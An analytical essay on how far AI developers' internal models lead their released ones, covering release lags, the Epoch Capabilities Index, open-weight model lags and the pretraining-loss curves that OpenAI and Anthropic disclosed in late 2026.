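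Scarce computing power forces a company to choose between serving customers and doing research. One participant, formerly at a leading AI company, guessed that $100,000 of computing might do research work worth $1,000,000 in salaries. If that were generally true, companies would have good reason to sell very little. In practice, known shortages have caused short delays. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company had run out of the necessary chips, and subscribers to the cheaper paid plan waited about a week longer than those on the most expensive one. Shortages may have a larger effect on which model a company sells than on when it sells it. A doctoral student among the participants expected developers to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper ones distilled from it. Customers would then get a new model on time, but not the best one.

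Withholding the large model would also protect it from copying, since competitors need to query a model to distil it. Anthropic took a less drastic approach with Fable 5 by including a classifier that detects distillation attempts.

Gaining an advantage in research is the hardest motive to test. Participants mentioned competitive advantage more often than any other reason for secrecy, but a company that withheld a model to get ahead of its rivals would have little reason to announce it. Fable 5 provides partial evidence, because one of its classifiers detects requests for work on developing leading language models, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips, and sends them to an older model. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up other developers who may take fewer precautions. Whatever the motive, Anthropic's own staff can use the new model for this work while its competitors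 cannot.

The six participants who declined to choose between internal use and public release came closest to what Anthropic did with this model. Anthropic sold access to most of the model's abilities but withheld some of the most sensitive ones, including part of the ability the researchers had asked about, so a single date can't describe the model's release.

### How far ahead are the companies?

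People who have worked at OpenAI have described the gap as small. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, said in 2024 that the models inside the labs were "not that far ahead" of those the public could use for free, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his site. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had helped to launch Codex and had just left the company, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* in July 2025 that most models, even the most advanced, tended to reach the API quickly. A team built Codex in seven weeks. By February 2025, about three months before customers got Codex, staff had been using internal coding tools to great effect.

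Outside observers often assume a gap of about six months between when a model is finished and when it is released. That figure may come from GPT-4, whose lag was close to six months. Others object that it is too high as a general rule, and that internal models are several months ahead only on particular tasks. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, say only that the gap is "weeks or months".

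These statements are more compatible than they look, because a model announced only a few months later can be much more capable. OpenAI announced o1 a few months after Murati's remark, and it was far better at competition mathematics than the company's previous flagship. French-Owen's account appeared in the same month that OpenAI announced its Olympiad model, which it did not plan to release for several months. An engineer could accurately describe how fast most models reached customers without knowing about that one. French-Owen also describes the company as very secretive, with staff unable to discuss their work in detail with outsiders and some internal discussion channels restricted. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's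 chief executive. Employees could still be unaware of important models.

The table contains only three start dates, too few to settle the matter. The lag was seven months for GPT-4, 15 weeks from Mythos Preview to a comparable model on general sale, and more than two years for Voice Engine's cloning function. The two language models come from different companies, and one lag is measured from the end of training while the other is measured from the first use of an early version, so they are not good evidence that the lag has halved since 2023.

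Such a table also tends to leave out ordinary releases, because developers disclose internal dates when they have something to explain or advertise, such as a dangerous model or a medal. OpenAI, for example, reports in its GPT-5.5 system card that it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, but this doesn't show how long staff had been using the model. If ordinary models go on sale within a few weeks of being finished, the disclosed cases overstate the typical lag.

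An average over released models can also understate the lag, because it leaves out models still in internal use, whose waits may be the longest. A company may also replace an internal model without ever selling it, so the model never gets a release date and people outside the company usually never hear of it. Rules that require developers to report on internal use may eventually fill some of these gaps. Until then, outsiders depend mostly on announcements. For example, mathematicians would have had no reason to know that OpenAI's unit distance model existed if it had failed to find a proof.

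## What indexes of released models measure

Release dates show how long customers waited for a model, but not how much better it was than the models they already had. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is meant to measure that improvement, but it covers only models with enough public test results, which leaves out most internal models.

### How the index works

Any one benchmark can distinguish between models over only part of the range of ability. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100%, so models released a few years apart may have no useful test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to place such models on one scale. The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

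They assume that each model has a single level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.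 ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near 145, and worse at separating two that are both far above or both far below it.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks that the group currently uses to score 264 models. Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores for guessing and for faulty questions. On a test with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so 25% counts as zero. In the original version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, 40% of the questions were faulty, so a score of 30% counts as 50%. If testers ran a model with several settings, only its best result on each benchmark counts.

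Epoch AI then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores it has. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. An early model and a recent one may share no benchmark, but the method can still compare them through models from the years between, which took some of the early tests and some of the recent ones. Epoch AI currently scores a model only if it has at least four results between 10% and 90%, since results outside that range give little information about its capability.

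The equation does not fix the scale by itself. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so a model at 150 is not 50% more capable than one at 100. Every other model's margin of error describes its position relative to those two.

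### The trend since September 2024

Epoch AI found that the highest score among released models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Both figures come from straight lines fitted to the scores of models that held the top score when they came out, 13 with reasoning and ten without.

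These were the highest scores in the data that Epoch AI used for this analysis, which it collected on 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

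The four models are within a point and a half of each other, and each has an interval about six points wide, so their order means very little. Scores have risen a good deal since. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported on 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new one later that month. Extending the September trend line to Fable 5.2's release date gives about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174, so the new record was at the top of that interval.

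### From points to months

At an average of 14 points a year, the top score rises by about 1.2 points a month, so a model 8 points below the best one is almost seven months behind. But the top score rises in steps, when companies release new models, so analysts usually look up when a released model first reached a given score.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the method. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.0 in Epoch AI's September data. The trend line reached that score at the end of August 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 between seven and eight months behind. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which gives a lag of five months. However, Gemini 3 Pro is only two points ahead, and the margins of error overlap. If we count the two as level, the first model clearly ahead of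 Kimi K2.6 is GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December, and the lag is a little over four months.

Epoch AI uses the most lenient of these approaches in its own estimate. It refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. It applied this test to every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The lenient test explains why a gap of 8 points can correspond to four months in Epoch AI's report and nearly seven on the trend line.

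In an earlier estimate, from October 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. This figure is often quoted as three months. The gap varied widely. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini. Given that range and some changes in method, the two estimates are weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

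### How far behind are open-weight models?

Other estimates come from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. Another 2026 analysis compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks.

| Source | Period or date | Basis | Lag in months |
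|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | nine public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | eight private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI | after June 2026 | cybersecurity tests | 4–7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | cybersecurity version of the ECI | 6–7 |
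| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | general benchmark scores | 3 |

The measured lag differs most between public and private benchmarks. The 17-benchmark analysis sets thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measures how long after the first closed model an open-weight model crosses each one. DeepSeek-R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. The lag was almost twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions developers could not see. This is probably because makers of open-weight models train more heavily on public benchmarks or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Epoch AI gives a similar reason why its own four-month estimate may be too low.

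The private figure could be too high. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and the hosted versions sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. Closed developers have also had some access to at least two of the benchmarks that the analysis treats as private. Both problems would make open-weight models look further behind. But according to the analysis, the gap in everyday work may be even wider than on private tests, because large closed developers have more business customers to learn from. That is plausible, though it cannot be confirmed from the benchmark data.

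Lags also depend on the subject. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer exercises in simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for previous open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the next version, GLM-5.3, trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

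A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability if the leading models have just improved quickly. AISI observed some of the largest jumps in its cybersecurity tests in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model that matched a closed one from February was only four months behind in June, but the April jumps happened during those four months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described this model, GLM-5.2, as "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" in cybersecurity.

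Raschka's figure is lower partly because it describes one model on one day. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then drops. An average over several months includes the long waits as well as the days just after a release.

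Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by 4.4 months. This is close to Epoch AI's figure, even though Mozilla campaigns for open-source software and might be expected to favour a low estimate. Mozilla fitted its estimate to data from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. A gap of that size means closed models can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models can.

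These estimates all measure the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. They do not predict how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. They also include only closed models that outsiders could test, so estimating the gap between the best open-weight model and the research frontier requires adding the closed models' release lag, which is much harder to measure.

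### Mythos Preview as a test

Claude Mythos Preview, the restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, does not appear in Epoch AI's September data. But Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version applies Epoch AI's method to a mix of internal and external benchmarks. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with the public ones, but they can be used to compare Anthropic's own models.

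In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of eight of its models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year, close to Epoch AI's 14 for the whole market. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, or five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, which went on general sale nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, was about 1 point above the line, within the margin of error.

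The public index gave little sign of this jump in April. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best public score rose from 155.0 with Opus 4.6 in early February to 155.9 with Opus 4.7 in mid-April, more slowly than the trend. Fable 5, released less than eight weeks later, scores 162.5. The public scores therefore made Anthropic appear to fall behind in the spring and leap ahead in June, although its staff had been using Mythos Preview since February.

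The index was less misleading about the market as a whole, because other companies were also improving. If Mythos Preview had scored the same as Fable 5 on the public scale, it would have been about 3 points above Epoch AI's trend line on the day Anthropic announced it, or two to three months ahead. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7, about two weeks later. The estimate for Mythos Preview is a rough guess. It could be too high because Fable 5 is a newer model, or too low because Fable 5's safeguards block some requests. Still, it suggests that, as far as this model was concerned, anyone who used the public index to judge general capability in April was at most a few months out of date.

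That conclusion does not extend to cybersecurity, the reason Anthropic restricted the model. A single index averages over many skills, and Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very capable in its own field. Ho and colleagues found smaller differences of this kind among ordinary products. Compared with what their overall capability predicted, Claude models did better on a programming benchmark and worse on one that requires working out where photographs were taken, while Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

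Anthropic also used its index to check whether progress was speeding up, and the result depended heavily on when it assumed the change began. With a break at Opus 4.5, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. There were so few models after either break that Mythos Preview largely determined the result. Opus 4.7 did not change it, because Anthropic counted only models that set a new high. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's products up to April gave no evidence that progress had sped up.

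### Does a point always mean the same thing?

The comparisons of rates above assume that a point is the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. The distances on the ECI depend on the curve that Epoch AI assumes between capability and benchmark scores. On that curve, before the final rescaling, a rise from 27% to 50% on a typical benchmark counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. A differently shaped curve could fit the data equally well but give different distances.

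Lewis accepts that changing the curve would not alter the overall picture much. The ECI has a correlation of about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models, so most of its information is in the order. A more serious problem is that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as earlier ones. They also concentrate on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. Part of the change from 6 to 14 points a year could therefore come from the tests. Lewis points out that the acceleration does not appear on WeirdML, a single benchmark that changes in the mix of benchmarks cannot affect.

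Epoch AI agrees in its *FAQ* that a score has no meaning in isolation, but says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and that a steeper trend indicates faster progress. The best evidence for the index is that it predicts results on other measures. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. The estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

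A reader made a similar argument in the discussion under *General capability*, comparing the index with intelligence tests, where scores on different parts also tend to correlate. Lewis replied that this partly supports the idea that some models are generally more capable than others, but does not establish by how much. This seems right. The agreement with METR is also a weaker check than it was, because Epoch AI now includes METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks.

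The objection weakens the trend more than the open-weight lags. The date when a closed model first scored higher than Kimi K2.6 depends only on the order of the models and their release dates, so changing the scale without changing the order would not affect it. The claim that progress more than doubled in speed and the estimate that Mythos Preview was five months ahead of Anthropic's trend both depend on the distances between scores.

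Measuring time horizons in minutes and hours doesn't seem to fully avoid the problem of choosing a unit. Lewis notes that METR's figure was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to minutes, this one update would be a greater advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Another reader suggested taking the logarithm, which turns the curve into a straight line. That is a reasonable way to draw the graph, but it still requires someone to choose the unit.

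Readings for the strongest models are also unstable. METR fits a curve like the ECI's to a model's successes and failures, and the time horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. Opus 4.6 failed some of the short tasks. If we change those failures to successes, its time horizon falls by about a quarter, even though its results have improved. The failures had flattened the curve, and without them it drops more steeply and crosses 50% sooner. METR's margins of error also become very wide at the upper end of its range, where the most advanced models are.

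### Saturated and leaked benchmarks

Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks as models solve the old ones, and new benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. When few models do well on a test, there is little data on its difficulty, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* asked how Epoch AI would keep the scale consistent when today's tests are saturated. The index leaves out models from before 2023, so its history does not show how consistent the scale would stay through a complete change of benchmarks.

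New data can also change old scores, because Epoch AI recalculates every model's score when it updates the index. GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 in the data for the May 2026 report to 161.7 in September, a difference equal to about two months on the trend line. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 156.6 to 154.6 over the same period, moving from just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 to just behind it. A lag of a month or two between individual models can therefore disappear after an update.

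Leaked questions and training aimed at particular tests are a different problem, because they make products look better than they are. If the best product's score overstates its ability, the score isn't a reliable minimum for the frontier. Epoch AI says it reduces the risk of selective reporting by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Only 14 of the 59 benchmarks rely on developers' own reports, and most of those are older tests. But Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can still train for a benchmark, so the index may overestimate some models.

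*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends tracking specific milestones instead of combining them into one number, and comparing samples of different models' work side by side. Milestones cannot provide a rate of progress, but they have an advantage for judging the research frontier because a company can demonstrate one with a model that nobody outside the company can test. OpenAI's unit distance proof was evidence about an internal model as soon as mathematicians had checked it, whereas Epoch AI needs results from at least four benchmarks to score a model.

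## What developers have disclosed about unreleased models

OpenAI's unit distance proof showed that the company had a strong internal model, but not how much better that model was in general than the ones on sale. In late 2026 two companies published figures that allow this comparison. On 22 November OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, from GPT-3.5 to one it had not released. Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives a similar curve for Claude that includes three internal models.

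Companies rarely share such figures, because rivals can use them to work out who is ahead. Pachocki acknowledges this drawback but considers shared safety standards more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits to pretraining loss, while Kaplan argues that loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. Some of the reasons why loss is hard to regulate also make it hard to interpret as a sign of where the research frontier is.

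### What pretraining loss measures

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure the loss, researchers give the model text it did not train on and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If the text has N tokens and the model gave them the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

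log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a line of code probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30. Their average, 1.15, is the log-perplexity, which would be zero if the model had predicted every token perfectly. The perplexity is e raised to the power of 1.15, or about 3.2, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens.

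*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports Pachocki's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and the unreleased model, at 0.732, about 48%.

Researchers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so it describes the base model, which is produced by pretraining alone. Products built on the same base model share one loss. Unlike a benchmark, loss has no perfect score that strong models soon reach. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

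### Internal models on the two curves

The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 gives the fullest account of both curves in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The table shows the report's figures for the newest models, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Model | Available to | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | customers | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI only | 0.732 | not published |
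| Claude Fable 5 | customers | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | customers | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | customers | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | customers | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic only | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic only | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic only | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's internal model has a loss 0.029 lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra, its best released model. Anthropic's newest internal model has a loss 0.012 lower than that of Fable 5.2 and scores 6.9 points higher on the index. These figures do not show that OpenAI has the larger lead, because the companies evidently measure loss on different text, and perhaps in different units. Claude's losses are about a third of those of OpenAI models with similar scores.

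Anthropic's 6.9-point lead is easier to interpret. It exceeds the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but at the recent rate of about 29 points a year, it amounts to a little under three months of progress. 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a report on an investigation by METR, says that scores on Anthropic's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

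The September model is the strongest evidence against judging Anthropic by its products. It scores 2.4 points higher than Fable 5.2 and has a lower loss. If the dates on Anthropic's chart mark when the models existed, Anthropic had this stronger model more than five weeks before Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November. 机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September as well. This may be a mistake, or Anthropic may have dated the model by its training, in which case customers waited about two months for it.

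METR had already seen some internal Claude models when it spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its report, published a month before Kaplan's, gives a score of 178.6 for "Model 4", an unreleased model trained in September and October. Opus 5.5 scored 174.5 in that report, about three points less than in Kaplan's figures. Model 4 led Opus 5.5 by 4.1 points and Kaplan's September model led it by 4.4, so they may well be the same model if Anthropic recalculated its index between the two reports. In that case, the lead over Opus 5.5 would be much better established than either score.

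Other internal models on METR's graph are closer to the products. On the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) pointed out that two of them have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. dprkay thinks they are different saved versions of the same pretrained models. So a model labeled "internal" may be a new generation or just another version of a model customers can already buy.

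OpenAI has not published an index score for its internal model, but the loss figures give some indication of the company's release lag. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong user, gw (2026), guesses from the chart's labels that the system behind the Navier–Stokes proof was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. If so, customers got the base model in November, about two months after OpenAI published the proof. By then the company had already trained a better base model.

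### A sudden fall in 2026

METR fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data. According to Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. They later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how they fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They left the internal model out of the fit. One good reason to do so is that OpenAI's chart places released models at their release dates but can place an unreleased one only at its evaluation date, so mixing the two would make progress look faster than it was.

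Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss on this curve hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Over that period OpenAI's products improved greatly, mostly because of reasoning and other training after the base model. Customers who inferred from the products that pretraining was advancing quickly would have been wrong. By 2026 the opposite mistake was more likely, because many people had concluded that pretraining had reached its limits. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the curve as rare evidence from a closed developer that it had not.

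OpenAI measured all the models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it admits is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the break is an artefact, since companies now train models more heavily on code. A model could then become much better at predicting code without improving as much elsewhere. Vladimir Ivanov tested this on open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. He calculated loss separately on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. The three measures agreed closely, and choosing a different one barely changed the results. That makes Ord's explanation less likely, although OpenAI may have shifted towards code more than the makers of open-weight models did.

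A change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, could also distort the curve. Suppose the negative logarithms for a passage add up to 400. The log-perplexity is 1.0 if the tokenizer divides the passage into 400 tokens and 1.11 if it produces 360 longer ones, even though the model has predicted the text equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and generally produces fewer tokens, so an uncorrected figure would make GPT-4o look too weak compared with GPT-4. This could account for some of the flat stretch after 2023, but not for the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

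Even if the break is real, it may not continue. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, in similar terms. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, which leaves enough time for another scale-up between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. On this account, the rate of 0.156 a year is mainly the result of OpenAI catching up, and it should slow once OpenAI has done so.

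Anthropic's curve fits this explanation fairly well. METR concluded that Claude's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling before then. Claude's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025, and then to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It fell another 0.013 with Fable 5.2, and almost as much again with the newest internal model. So nearly half of Anthropic's progress on this measure since April is in models that customers cannot use.

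The public capability indexes don't show the break either. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers say in a research note of 5 December that neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a corresponding change in 2026. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a benchmark may let it write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Models could have improved first at using those tokens and then at prediction, and their scores might have risen at a similar rate throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that its notes go through less review than its reports. If the hypothesis is right, a steady trend in products could hide a large change in its cause.

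### Capabilities that loss does not capture

Kaplan's strongest evidence against relying on loss comes from models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already sold. The scores are again from Anthropic's index, and the losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
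| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. OpenAI achieved most of this gain with reinforcement learning, whose effect the loss cannot measure. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, meaning it was better at predicting text, but it was less capable than both o1 and o3 and scored 12 points below o3.

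But the same figures show why loss is worth measuring. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are a fairer comparison, since OpenAI trained neither as a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and it scored 10 points higher. The loss difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's internal model is about the same, at 0.029. Adding 10 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score to estimate the internal model's would be risky, because GPT-4.5 was also the newer model and may have benefited from better later training. Still, there is no reason to assume that a difference of 0.029 is trivial.

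Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted the equation

ECI score = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date),

with log-perplexity adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The term c measures how fast scores rise among models whose base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress at the open-weight frontier (35% to 75%).

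The equation fits well, accounting for 90% of the variation in scores, but it is based on only 19 models. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. He warns that the result may not apply to closed models. If it does roughly apply, someone who knew only an internal model's loss would miss about half of a typical year's progress.

Loss is also a poor guide to which abilities a model has. According to *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), Pachocki associates GPT-4's loss with effective step-by-step reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. But he matched these levels to abilities that people had already observed. As the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky put it, nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and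 0.68, including some that nobody yet knows how to test. OpenAI's internal model has a loss of 0.732, and the company would reach that range in early 2027 if loss kept falling as fast as METR's fit suggests.

Small differences in loss are especially hard to judge near the lower limit. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal model could not reach zero loss, and nobody knows the lowest achievable loss on OpenAI's data. The step from 0.761 to 0.732 removed about 11% of the avoidable loss if that value is 0.50, and about 26% if it is 0.65. Pachocki thinks that as models approach the limit, small falls in loss may bring large gains in intelligence, but the curve does not show how close they are.

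### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would agree not to cross until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a better tool for monitoring models' written reasoning. He names four difficulties: the losses of different companies' models are hard to compare, losses do not correspond to particular practical tasks, they miss improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows their lower limit.

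Loss appeals to regulators for much the same reasons as it appeals to outside observers. It summarises a broad range of ability in one number, it does not saturate, and a company can measure it before reinforcement learning, when the model may be less dangerous. Kaplan accepts these advantages and uses loss to forecast how strong Anthropic's models will be after pretraining, but he raises three objections to a limit based on loss. The first is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. For example, a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3.

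His second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it is. They could change how they reduce the learning rate (the size of each training step) towards the end of training, add objectives besides predicting the next token, or leave the test text in a format the model had rarely seen. These changes need not weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for a low loss. By contrast, a company would have to sell a worse model or misreport its results to look weak on a general capability index.

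This objection depends on the limit. Before 2026, companies gained little by making their pretraining look bad, and OpenAI's published figures are probably not distorted in this way. Once a limit existed, loss would become a less reliable indicator of how advanced internal models were at the companies where that estimate mattered most.

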